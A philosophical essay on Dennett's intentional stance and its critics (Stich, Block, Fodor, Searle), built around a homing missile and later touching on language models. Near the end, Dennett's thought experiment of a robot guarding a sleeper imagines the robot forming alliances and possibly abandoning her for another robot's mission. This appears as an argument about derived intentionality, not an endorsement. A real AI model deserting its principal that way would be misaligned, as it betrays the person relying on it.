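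The pilot can also reason that the missile will follow a decoy if it mistakes the decoy for his aircraft. This is true but of little use, because he doesn't know what the missile would mistake for an aircraft. A decoy that looks exactly like his plane to him may not affect the missile's sensor at all. The intentional stance helps him predict the chase much more than it helps him end it, because any prediction from the stance depends on what information the system has, and he needs to know something about the design to find that out.

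A pilot who correctly predicts a missile's movements by treating it as having a goal would not learn from this how the missile works. Dennett argues that an intentional prediction does not assume any particular design, so a correct prediction cannot support one design over another. After ten correct predictions, the pilot can be fairly sure that the missile steers well, but he cannot tell whether it follows one rule or fifty.

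### Borrowed intelligence

Dennett compares explanations like the one that uses the pilot to borrowing money. Anyone who explains behaviour by messages or commands inside a system takes out "a loan of intelligence", because something in the system has to understand them. Repaying the loan means showing how parts that understand nothing can produce the same behaviour.

If we say the missile turned because it "believed" the ship was to the left, we still have to explain what this belief consists in. For a missile with one rule, the explanation is that a signal from the left moves the fins, which turn the missile left. This explanation doesn't require anything inside the missile to understand anything.

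An engineer can explain the missile's turn without mentioning beliefs, but that does not show that the missile has none. Dennett wanted to explain human intelligence in a similar way, through the design of the brain, and to explain that design through natural selection. If a complete account of a mechanism were enough to rule out beliefs, the success of brain science would rule out people's beliefs too. The engineer's account does show that the turn can be explained without beliefs, but a player facing a good chess computer cannot yet explain its moves that way in practice.

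### The lectern that wants to stay put

If accurate prediction were all that mattered, the intentional stance would apply to everything. Dennett gave *True Believers* as a lecture, and he illustrated this problem with the lectern in front of him. A fully rational lectern that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there would stay put, so the intentional stance predicts the lectern's behaviour correctly.

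Dennett rejects the lectern case because attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power. Anyone who does so already knows that it will stay put and chooses its attitudes to match. Other attitudes would fit equally well, such as a desire to travel and a belief that someone has nailed it to the floor.

The missile is a better example than the previous one because the pilot predicts its turn before he makes his own, and his prediction depends on the desire he attributes to it. If he assumed it wanted to get away from him, he would predict a turn the other way and be wrong.

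But the engineer learns no more from attributing a desire to the missile than the audience learned from attributing one to the lectern. This raises the question of whether the missile has beliefs for the pilot but not for the engineer. Dennett calls it intolerable that something could be a believer from one person's point of view but not from a cleverer person's, though he admits that some of his earlier writing invited this reading. In 1981 he argues that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. Critics have disputed whether this fact is enough to make a belief real.

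The intentional stance can also succeed while requiring very little of the thing it describes. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and that one could protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice is sensible and easy to remember, though nobody designed lightning and it has no sensors. An officer who says that a missile "was fooled" by a decoy may mean no more than the electrician did.

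### What a thermostat's states are about

Dennett considers the thermostat a more serious example of an intentional system than the lectern, but still a very poor one. One might grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. That is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of a room, heat or a boiler. It would be safer to say it can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be less F it should do K.

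The letters matter because the same control device, with a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about the temperature of this room only because somebody attached it to this room's boiler.

Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an ear, so that someone can tell it the room is cold, and an eye that can recognise shivering people. He adds some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude it is probably in a cold place. He lets it choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing.

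Each addition to the thermostat reduces the number of other jobs it could do without a redesign. A device that looks for shivering people and buys heating fuel could not control a train's speed if someone simply moved it there. It also becomes harder to change the device's surroundings without it detecting the change and responding. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is left in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He finds no "magic moment" when this happens, and the difference between a thermostat and a person is a very large difference of degree.

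A missile with one steering rule is near the simple end. At most, its internal state can be described as "the A is to the left", where A is whatever the sensor is tracking. A similar sensor and rule, mounted on a stand, could keep a dish pointing at a satellite or a panel pointing at the sun, so "It believes that the ship is to the left" is more specific than the device justifies.

Suppose engineers give a missile's guidance system a second kind of sensor, stored outlines of ships, a map of the coast and a way to search again after losing contact. They could no longer expect this equipment to work on a solar panel. The missile might also turn away from a decoy with the wrong outline, so a decoy would have to imitate a ship in several ways at once to mislead it. On Dennett's account, the system's states are now more specifically about ships, and "it was fooled" describes more of what happened.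 These states still do not amount to an intention to hit a ship, since a harbour's traffic-control system might have all the same equipment.

### Two readings of the design stance

Treating the missile as though it wanted its target works well, and *True Believers* gives two explanations of why the same approach works for a thermostat. The first is that somebody designed it well, which is true but not very informative, and which seems to bring in the designer's purposes. The second describes how the machinery works, without referring to purposes.

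Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found that Dennett's own writing is unclear about this. He often denies that a designer's intentions settle what an object is for. A person can buy an old flat-iron as a doorstop, and a large mainframe computer could serve as an anchor for a boat. But when he describes predicting the chess computer from its program, it is natural to take this as knowledge of how its programmers meant it to work. He also writes about natural selection as "Mother Nature", a designer who has reasons. Vermaas and colleagues therefore propose two stances in place of one:

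- In the teleological design stance, the predictor gives the object a purpose and its parts functions, without assuming that anyone designed it.
- In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes that somebody else, a rational agent with goals and beliefs, gave the object its purpose and its parts their functions.

They argue that people use both. After an explosion in a gas tank, investigators may find that a switch gave off a spark and so functioned as a detonator. Unless they suspect a crime, they don't suppose anyone designed it to do so. But archaeologists sometimes need to consider the maker's beliefs. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have produced electricity, so someone who looks only at what the vessels would be good for may conclude they were batteries. A rival explanation is that they held sacred scrolls and their makers thought these metals would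 protect the scrolls from divine terror.

The torpedo with the faulty depth gauge raises the same problem, since someone who knew nothing about its makers might decide that its function was to run deep. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whom Vermaas and colleagues discuss, argued in 1987 that any claim that an artefact malfunctions refers to what its designers or users intended. Canguilhem made a similar argument.

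### Explaining the missile "without intention"

"It turned because engineers built it to follow that signal" ascribes no intention to the missile. If this is the intentional designer stance, it ascribes intentions to the engineers, who wanted missiles to reach ships and believed that following the signal would do it. Attributing the intention to the makers is close to Jonas's view.

The teleological design stance leaves out the makers but still depends on someone's purposes. Vermaas and colleagues use John Searle's view that functions are capacities people assign to things in light of their own values or aims. The missile's sensor registers the direction of the ship and also slightly warms the casing. An analyst who calls registering the direction its function does so because he wants to know how the missile reaches ships. Of the stances considered here, only the physical stance explains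 the missile's turn without relying on anyone's purposes or treating anything as an agent.

The equation turn = k × error describes how the missile moves whether or not anyone has assigned a function to its parts. People can therefore use this mechanical explanation to predict what the missile will do without referring to purposes, although they need purposes to say that k has the wrong value.

Vermaas and colleagues also rank the stances by how much each assumes. The physical stance assumes least, followed by the teleological design stance, the intentional stance, and the intentional designer stance, which adds a designer and treats that designer as a rational agent. By this ranking, "engineers designed it to follow ships" assumes more than "it wants to reach the ship". Most people would probably call the statement about engineers more cautious, and they would have a point, because several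 uncontroversial assumptions can be safer than one doubtful one. Nobody doubts that engineers have goals and beliefs, but whether the missile has them is in dispute.

Philosophers have also disagreed about which of the design and intentional stances depends on the other. Ruth Millikan imagined an organism that had acquired rational dispositions entirely by accident. Anyone who knew this would be foolish to expect it to go on behaving rationally, so she concluded that the intentional stance needs support from the design stance. Matthew Ratcliffe argued that the design stance depends on the intentional stance, because nobody can see a thing as designed without already thinking of a designer. Vermaas and colleagues reconcile the two views by taking Millikan to mean the teleological design stance and Ratcliffe to mean the intentional designer stance.

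This works better for Ratcliffe than for Millikan. Millikan's argument depends on how the organism acquired its dispositions, and the teleological design stance requires no such history. Her point is close to Bennett's about coincidence, and it does explain the pilot's confidence. He expects the missile to follow his next turn because he assumes that somebody built it to do so.

Thinking about the builders can even let us make predictions that we couldn't make from the missile's supposed desires. Vermaas and colleagues mention websites that ask European customers for their state as well as their country. A rational agent dealing with Europeans would have no reason to ask this, but the request makes sense if the form's designer had particular beliefs about addresses. Similarly, suppose the pilot learns that the missile's engineers expected only fast targets and made it ignore slow ones. By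 treating the engineers as the rational agents, he can predict that the missile won't pursue a slow aircraft, even though a missile that simply wanted to hit an aircraft would.

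## 1981 to 2026: does successful prediction show real beliefs and aims?

A pilot who treats a missile as if it wants to hit him will predict most of its turns. In the 1980s several philosophers accepted that such predictions often work, but denied that their success shows that anything has beliefs or aims. They were writing mainly about people, so anyone who uses their arguments to show that a missile has no aims should check whether the same arguments would also rule out beliefs in people.

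In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, asking whether a man has a certain belief is like asking whether he has a virus, because there is a fact inside him that observers can only guess at, well or badly. On the other view, which Dennett calls interpretationism, it is more like asking whether he has style or talent. Instrumentalists treat beliefs as devices for calculating what someone will do, which need not match anything inside the person. Dennett sometimes accepted the label "instrumentalist", and he compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in physics but are not physical parts of objects.

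### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

The intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people are often irrational. This is the main objection Stich (2011) raises in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. But an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he got a sum wrong, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Neither of these ordinary explanations makes sense for an ideally rational agent. Stich concludes that if "belief" meant only what the stance ascribes, people could no longer describe their own mistakes, and psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have no coherent subject.

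Dennett held that people doubt someone's rationality only as a last resort. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change. People's first thought is that he is not very good at sums yet, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is cheating.

Dennett also suggested that natural selection would have given animals mostly true beliefs and rational ways of forming them. But selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything that looks similar will be wrong about many harmless foods, but may live longer because it also avoids the harmful ones.

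Stich thinks Dennett's best reply is to allow for imperfect agents, with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning. Dennett doubted this. He thought that building a permitted level of error into the theory would be like adding a rule to chess that makes a game legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. Later he accepted that people learn a great deal about each other's particular failings, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a framework that still assumes rationality.

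Stich thought that people compare others with themselves, not with an ideal. On this view, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" and mean it. The similarity depends partly on what else he would conclude. The boy's mistake is easy to describe because everybody makes mistakes like it. It is much harder to describe a man who sees the red warning light, remembers that it means "evacuate", is paying attention and has no motive for delay, but never thinks to order an evacuation.

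The missile does badly by Stich's standard. A sailor who believes that the ship is to his left will also conclude that it is not to his right, that it is afloat and that there are probably people on it. The missile's signal only makes it turn. The standard may be too narrow, though. Intelligent aliens could reason so differently from us that we could not say what they believed, but it would be odd to conclude that they believed nothing.

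### Every answer in a table

Dennett allowed that two systems can share all their beliefs and desires even if their programs differ. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine with a program so crude that Dennett's claim seems hard to accept. Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, but the machine is a problem for Dennett too.

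Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one person's replies are always sensible. They might base that person's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the questioner answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and repeats the process. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

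Block compares a machine that looks up stored answers to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and plays as well as they do by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns his method will stop thinking he is a genius, though his moves are as good as before. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a thing produces its behaviour. He would count Martians as intelligent even if they reasoned quite differently from humans, and he claims only that looking up stored answers is not enough.

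Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. Using figures he admits are arbitrary, he supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, including cases that could never arise in practice.

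That is a good answer to a proposed definition, but it is less effective against the more modest claim that, in the actual world, anything whose behaviour we can predict this well from the intentional stance has the right sort of processing inside it. Bennett quotes a similar remark by Dennett, that any interesting intentional system would need highly complex structure and processing. But anyone who replies this way accepts that the machine's internal processing matters, which is all Block wanted to show.

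A simple homing missile whose sensor distinguishes 64 directions would need a table of only 64 entries, one turn for each direction. Engineers could replace the steering rule with this table and nobody watching the missile would notice. It would be strange to say that the missile had lost a desire, so Block's argument does not identify what the missile lacks. It does show that a pilot cannot conclude that the missile wanted to hit the plane just from having predicted every turn. The pilot also needs some assumption about what produced the turns.

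### A body run from Mars

Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that a computer on Mars controls by radio, making it behave just as a person would. Predictions from the intentional stance would succeed, but Peacocke thought the body had no beliefs or desires because its behaviour had the wrong kind of source.

Dennett considered a similar case in a passage that Stich quotes. He accepted that discovering that some "people" were "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians" would upset our views about believers and moral agents. Stich replied that this should not trouble Dennett, because the puppets are as predictable as before. If discovering the remote control would change our minds about whether they have beliefs, we must have meant more by "belief" than a convenience for prediction.

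It is less clear what is wrong with the source. Distance alone can't be the problem, because if surgeons moved a woman's brain into the next room and connected it to her body by radio, she would presumably keep her beliefs. If Martians choose each movement themselves, the beliefs and desires behind the movements are theirs. If the computer merely looks up answers in a table, it is Block's machine operating from farther away. But if the computer does much the same work as a human brain, one can reply that the body and the computer together make up a believer, part of which is on Mars. Peacocke's conclusion is therefore less convincing the more the computer works like a brain.

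A missile steered by a distant officer is a real case of remote control. A sailor who thinks "It is trying to hit us" will predict its turns. He is right that something is trying to hit him, but the aim is the officer's, not the missile's. Successful prediction may therefore depend on a real aim without showing whose aim it is.

### Causes in the head

Jerry Fodor thought that explaining actions by beliefs works only because beliefs are real internal causes. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) describes his 1987 claim that whenever a belief explains an action, a state inside the person has the same content as the belief and helps produce the action. Fodor also thought these states were rather like sentences written in the brain.

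The argument that reasons such as beliefs cause actions goes back to a challenge from Donald Davidson. A captain might have two reasons to leave port, a storm warning and a quarrel with the harbourmaster, but leave only because of the warning. He had both reasons, so having a reason must differ from acting on it. Davidson answered that the reason the captain acted on caused him to leave. If beliefs are only calculating devices and not causes, it is hard to see what the difference could be.

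Dennett's favourite counterexample was a chess program whose programmer said that it thought "it should get its queen out early". This description helped people predict its play, but nothing inside the program stood for getting the queen out early. In Chandler's account of how this could happen, the program favours both aggressive moves and moves with its less valuable pieces. Early in the game those pieces can make few aggressive moves, so the queen tends to come out. Fodor could reply that this is a loose use of "thinks", which explains nothing by itself. People used to call all sorts of liquids water until chemists found that H₂O accounted for the central cases. Psychologists may likewise find that only internal states with the right content explain behaviour.

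Dennett replied in 1991 that philosophers like Fodor had too narrow an idea of causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does, and Dennett thought that anyone who finds a dependable difference of this kind has found a cause. That seems right about the sign, but Fodor could agree and add that the sign works only because reading it puts a belief into people's heads.

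The missile meets part of Fodor's requirement, because it has an internal signal that varies with the direction of the ship and causes the missile to turn. But it has no such state corresponding to a desire to reach the ship. If anything corresponds to that desire, it is the way the engineers connected the sensor to the fins.

Chandler suggests that an organism can "tacitly" desire a result if some piece of its behaviour has the function of bringing that result about and no internal state stands for it. His examples include a fungus that strangles roundworms. The proposal excludes planets, which follow Kepler's laws but have no function. If it were extended to machines, the missile would tacitly desire to reach ships. But its steering has that function because engineers gave it one, so this would not answer Jonas's complaint that the purpose belongs to somebody else.

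### The Martian physicist

In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett credits Robert Nozick with a thought experiment. Suppose Martians were so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they would see only particles moving. They could predict us without the intentional stance, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without it.

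*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* connects the Martian example to the lectern, which Dennett excluded because nobody needs the stance to predict it. If a thing has beliefs only when the stance is *required* for predicting it well, then people have beliefs from our point of view but not from that of the Martians, who can predict people without it. Whether something has beliefs would then depend on the observer, just as whether it is hard to lift depends on who is lifting it.

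Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict each movement of a broker's fingers as he orders shares without seeing that many other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. He adds that they could hardly avoid the pattern in their own case, since beings who observe, predict and argue have to think of themselves as doing so.

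An engineer is in much the same position with the missile as the Martian is with us, but she doesn't miss very much. She can see from the equation turn = k × error that the missile would have turned towards the ship wherever the ship had been. The equation covers all the alternatives the pilot has in mind when he says the missile is after him. Dennett's answer is therefore a much better defence of people's beliefs than of the missile's.

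### Bars in the noise

For this answer to work, Dennett needed to explain when a pattern is real and not just something an observer reads into the facts. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes a line of black squares. It then added random errors, more to some pictures than to others. The squares are almost perfect in one picture, speckled but easy to see in others, and completely destroyed in one.

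One way to transmit a picture exactly is to list its dots, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …" is shorter if there are not too many exceptions. The ruined picture has so many exceptions that this kind of description is no shorter than the full list. Dennett adapts this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

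Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on who is looking, so Dennett can say that the Martians overlook a pattern even though they don't need it. An imperfect pattern still counts, because a description that includes the exceptions can still be shorter than a list of every dot. People may also decide how much they care about the exceptions. They might want to know exactly which dots are wrong, or only that about a quarter of them are, or only that the picture shows black squares.

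Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It uses a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next step; otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every cell perfectly, like a Martian physicist.

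People who play with the grid soon start to talk about objects larger than single cells. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears one square further along a diagonal, so it seems to crawl. Gliders and similar objects could in principle be used to build a computer that plays chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. A person who realised that the machine was playing chess could work out the best move and predict the next configuration from it, instead of calculating trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. The prediction might fail, since the program may play badly or a stray glider may wreck the machine. But it would save a huge amount of calculation, even though the rule for the cells would still fully determine what happens.

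### A log of a thousand turns

Dennett's test applies quite easily to a missile. Suppose someone has a log of 1,000 turns, each to the left or right by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 32. There are 64 (2⁶) possible turns, so each one takes 6 bits to record and the full list takes 6,000 bits. Suppose also that the person receiving the log already knows where the ship was before each turn.

If every turn was towards the ship, a sender can say so once and leave out "left" or "right" each time, which saves one bit per turn. The steering rule saves much more, because it also gives the size of the turn. Suppose the rule is that the missile turns by half the error, rounded to the nearest degree, and that gusts of wind made it depart from the rule on 20 turns. The sender has to list these exceptions, using 10 bits to identify each turn and 6 bits to say what the missile did, so they take 20 ×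 16 = 320 bits. The table assumes that stating that the missile turns towards the ship takes 100 bits and that stating the rule takes 200 bits.

| Description of the log | Bits to state the pattern | Bits for what it leaves out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| "It turns towards the ship" | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| "It turns by half the error", with exceptions | 200 | 320 | 520 |

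Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, since both descriptions are shorter than the list. But the steering rule is about ten times shorter than the description in terms of the ship, and anyone who has the rule can work out that the missile turns towards the ship. For this log, adding the missile's goal to the message would only make it longer.

The goal looks like a better description if the receiver wants less detail. A captain may care only whether the missile went left or right each time. The full list is then 1,000 bits long, while "It turns towards the ship" still takes 100 bits and gives him all the detail he wants. The rule would give him information he has no use for.

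The description in terms of the ship also looks better if the turns come from many different missiles. If fifty missiles each made 20 of the turns, and each steered by a different kind of rule, stating the fifty rules would take 50 × 200 = 10,000 bits. That is more than listing the turns would take, while the description in terms of the ship would still take 5,100. This is close to Bennett's idea that a goal is worth citing when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites. But the advantage over the rules depends on how much data there is. If each missile made 1,000 turns, the list would take 300,000 bits and the description in terms of the ship about 250,000, while the fifty rules would still take only 10,000, apart from any exceptions.

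These calculations don't involve beliefs or desires. "It turns towards the ship" describes movements, and a log of a marble rolling back to the bottom of its bowl would compress just as well. Saying that the missile *wants* to reach the ship adds predictions about other situations, for instance that it will go round a rock. These predictions are wrong for a missile with one steering rule, so a longer log would need more exceptions. Compression can show that the missile's turns follow some pattern, but it would show a pattern of beliefs and desires only if attributing them shortened the log more than the plainer description does.

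### How real is a pattern?

Dennett called his position "mild realism" and placed it among four others. He put Fodor at the realist extreme, because Fodor wants the pattern in people's behaviour to come from a cleaner pattern in the brain. Dennett replied that a clear pattern can have messy causes. He made a second set of pictures by scattering dots more thickly around five positions and repeatedly letting small groups of neighbouring dots take the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although the process contained no instruction to print ten black dots. Many small processes in the brain might similarly produce beliefs that look neat from outside. The pictures show only that this is possible, and brain science has to find out whether it is true.

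Paul Churchland, at the other extreme, expected neuroscience to find a much better way to predict what people do, after which everyone would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett thought this was only a hunch, and that a description of someone's neurons might be more accurate but too laborious for anyone to use. For a simple missile, though, something like Churchland's prediction has already come true. The steering rule is easy to use and more accurate than talk of what the missile wants, so an engineer has little reason to talk that way.

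Richard Rorty doubted that any kind of realism explains why the intentional stance seems to succeed. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish it from astrology, which also has devoted followers who see patterns everywhere. He answers that nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". The pilot's predictions pass this test because he would win most bets on which way the missile will turn.

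Davidson's view was closest to Dennett's, but they disagreed about what to say when two interpretations of the same person both work. Davidson compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways of measuring the same temperature. Dennett thought the difference could be much more serious. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and each is usually right about what she will do. But Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Over the years neither has the better record. Dennett concluded that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

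This is hard to accept about Ella. Most people would say that either she intended to kill herself or she didn't, and that one of the two men was wrong about something very important. Dennett grants that a close look at the last few seconds would favour Brown, but he says that neither man was trying to predict at that level of detail. A realist will think that Ella's intention was found at exactly that level. An intention commits someone to doing a particular thing, so it doesn't seem like something that one interpreter can treat as noise.

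Two interpreters have less to argue about with a missile. One may say that it wants to reach the ship and the other that it wants to reach the strongest signal, and each may attribute his failed predictions to noise. But they can open the missile, find its steering rule, and use it to predict what the missile will do in every case where they disagree. The rule doesn't show which of the two things the missile "really" wanted, and there may be nothing more to find out.

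Later writers have tried to make Dennett's test stricter. Martínez and a co-author at the University of Barcelona base theirs on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. The receiver who already knew where the ship was is a simple case of this. Millhouse (2021) asks how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, and in a good case a short program can do it. A program that turns the missile's signal into "the source is 20 degrees to the left" would be very short, while one that found a game of chess in the vibrations of a rock would have to contain most of the game. Millhouse argues that this gives a firmer kind of realism than Dennett's. A short interpretation would support the claim that the missile has a state that tracks direction, but it would not be evidence that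 the missile wants anything.

### Usable attributions without belief

Similar questions have come up about large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post in memory of Dennett, argues that researchers already describe these models in terms of beliefs and goals. It says they are right to, because facts about circuits or training are little help in predicting a model's answer. One reader replied that people already use one version of the stance for thermostats and another for humans. Nobody who says that a thermostat "wants" a warm room expects it to make long-term plans. On this view, the stance predicts little about a language model until people have learned which of the usual assumptions apply to it. Even if the models' output is hard to tell from a human's, as the post claims, that does not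 settle whether they have beliefs, for the reason Block gave. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the term "quasi-belief". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. Similarly, a pilot could say that the missile has a quasi-desire to reach his aircraft, and turn away in time, without deciding whether it really wants anything.

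## 1980 to 2026: is a machine's purpose only borrowed from people?

A pilot who talks of a missile's quasi-desire can put off asking whether the missile really wants anything. The philosopher John Searle thought this question was easy to answer, and that people miss the answer because they use the same words about minds, sentences and lawns.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compares three remarks about thirst. A man who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty, and he really does want a drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. A gardener says that his lawn is thirsty, meaning that it lacks water and that he would be thirsty in its place. The lawn desires nothing, so it has only as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality at all. Finally, someone says that the French sentence "j'ai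 grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but only because French speakers use the sentence that way, so Searle calls the sentence's intentionality derived.

A missile can have derived intentionality. If engineers store the outline of a ship in its memory, the outline is about ships just as a map is about California, because people made it to represent ships. The same is true of a signal that the engineers read as the direction of the target. On Searle's view, "It wants the ship" is more like the remark about the lawn, because the missile has no desires.

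Derived intentionality lets a thing mean something but doesn't make it want anything, so it can't give a missile a desire derived from its crew. A printed sentence can be about a captain's wish to sink a ship, though neither the sentence nor the paper wishes for anything.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already suggested that it is natural to say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools extend people's purposes. He thought such as-if talk was harmless as long as nobody took it literally.

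### If as-if were enough

The computer scientist John McCarthy seemed to take talk of machines' beliefs literally. In 1979 he wrote that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if everything has beliefs. In 1992 he gave the example of a falling stone, which behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt² to get there. Everything obeys the laws of nature and so behaves as if it had some aim. If that were enough for having a mind, everything would have one.

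This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a mental description is true whenever it fits, but Dennett doesn't think that. He excluded the lectern because attributing desires to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, and he could say the same about the stone. The stone also doesn't correct its course, as the missile does, so one can deny that the stone has a goal and still think the missile has one, in a sense that requires no mind.

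Searle's example of the gut is closer to the missile. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" because it senses the food inside it and adjusts how fast it moves the food along. The gut corrects itself, as the missile does, but hardly anyone thinks it makes decisions the way a brain does.

The example depends on readers already agreeing about the gut. Searle says openly that he gives no argument for his claim that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. He thinks any theory of the mind has to start from such facts. He does point out that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and it is hard to imagine what would make a missile's signal a nervous belief rather than a secure one.

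### A steersman who knows nothing about ships

Searle's main argument in 1980 was about computer programs. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him Chinese symbols, and he looks up their shapes and passes other symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are questions about a story, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of the Chinese, but he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the same program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

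Some critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining the man there instead. Some of his symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies move the legs, but he doesn't know this.

The man's job would be easier in a simple missile that steers by a table of 64 entries. He receives a card, finds its symbol in a list and presses the matching button. The missile follows the ship just as well even if he believes he is sorting parcels. Unlike the pilot in Jonas's argument, he does not mean to reach the ship, so the missile can steer towards it without anyone aboard who has that aim.

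Other critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer works less well for the missile, because the man cannot memorise the sensor and the fins, which connect the symbols to the ship. It still seems right that the missile wants nothing, but its table is so short that most people would probably say so without hearing about the man.

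Searle says that a man-made machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and that other kinds of chemistry might work too, so he does not think being made by people rules out having a mind. The machine would need the brain's power to produce mental states, and he leaves it to science to find out what else has that power.

### A coin machine moves to Panama

Dennett replied in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He rejected the idea that people have "original" intentionality, which does not come from anyone else's purposes, while machines have only the derived kind. His first example was a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters.

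When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q. Entering Q for a disc is a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and discs.

Somebody then sends the machine to Panama, where a local company uses it to sell drinks for balboas. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine responds to both in the same way. The same physical state now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and accepting a US quarter has become a mistake, though the mechanism has not changed.

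How soon the meaning changes also depends on people. If the company chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, and later ones have meaning only once somebody has put the machine to use.

A homing device's purpose could change in the same way. A rescue service might buy homing devices from a navy and use them to carry life rafts to ships in distress. The devices' signals and turns would be the same as before, but their purpose would now be to save the people on the ships.

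Dennett expected Searle and Fodor to accept all this about a vending machine. They would not accept the same reasoning when he applied it to people. Suppose somebody secretly takes Jones, a man used to seeing horses, to a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. Dennett's opponents think that when Jones sees one, there must be a fact about whether he mistakenly believes it is a horse or correctly believes it is a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks that if both interpretations work equally well, there is no such fact, just as there is none for the vending machine.

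### Asleep until 2401

Dennett then imagined a woman who wants to see the 25th century. A capsule can keep her asleep until 2401, but it needs energy and protection, and she can't rely on her descendants to provide them. If she puts it in a fixed building, somebody may build a road through the site. So she builds a robot that can carry the capsule away from danger.

Because she will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, anticipate threats and deal with other robots that need the same supplies, perhaps by forming alliances. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may be bad for her. Another robot might persuade it to abandon her for a different mission.

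Dennett's argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who thinks that machines have only derived intentionality must say that all the robot's aims are derived from the sleeper's, because she built it to protect her.
2. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, living things are "survival machines" for their genes. They exist because bodies like theirs helped to preserve those genes.
3. People are therefore in the robot's position, with their genes in place of the sleeper.
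4. So if the robot's aims are derived, people's aims are derived too.

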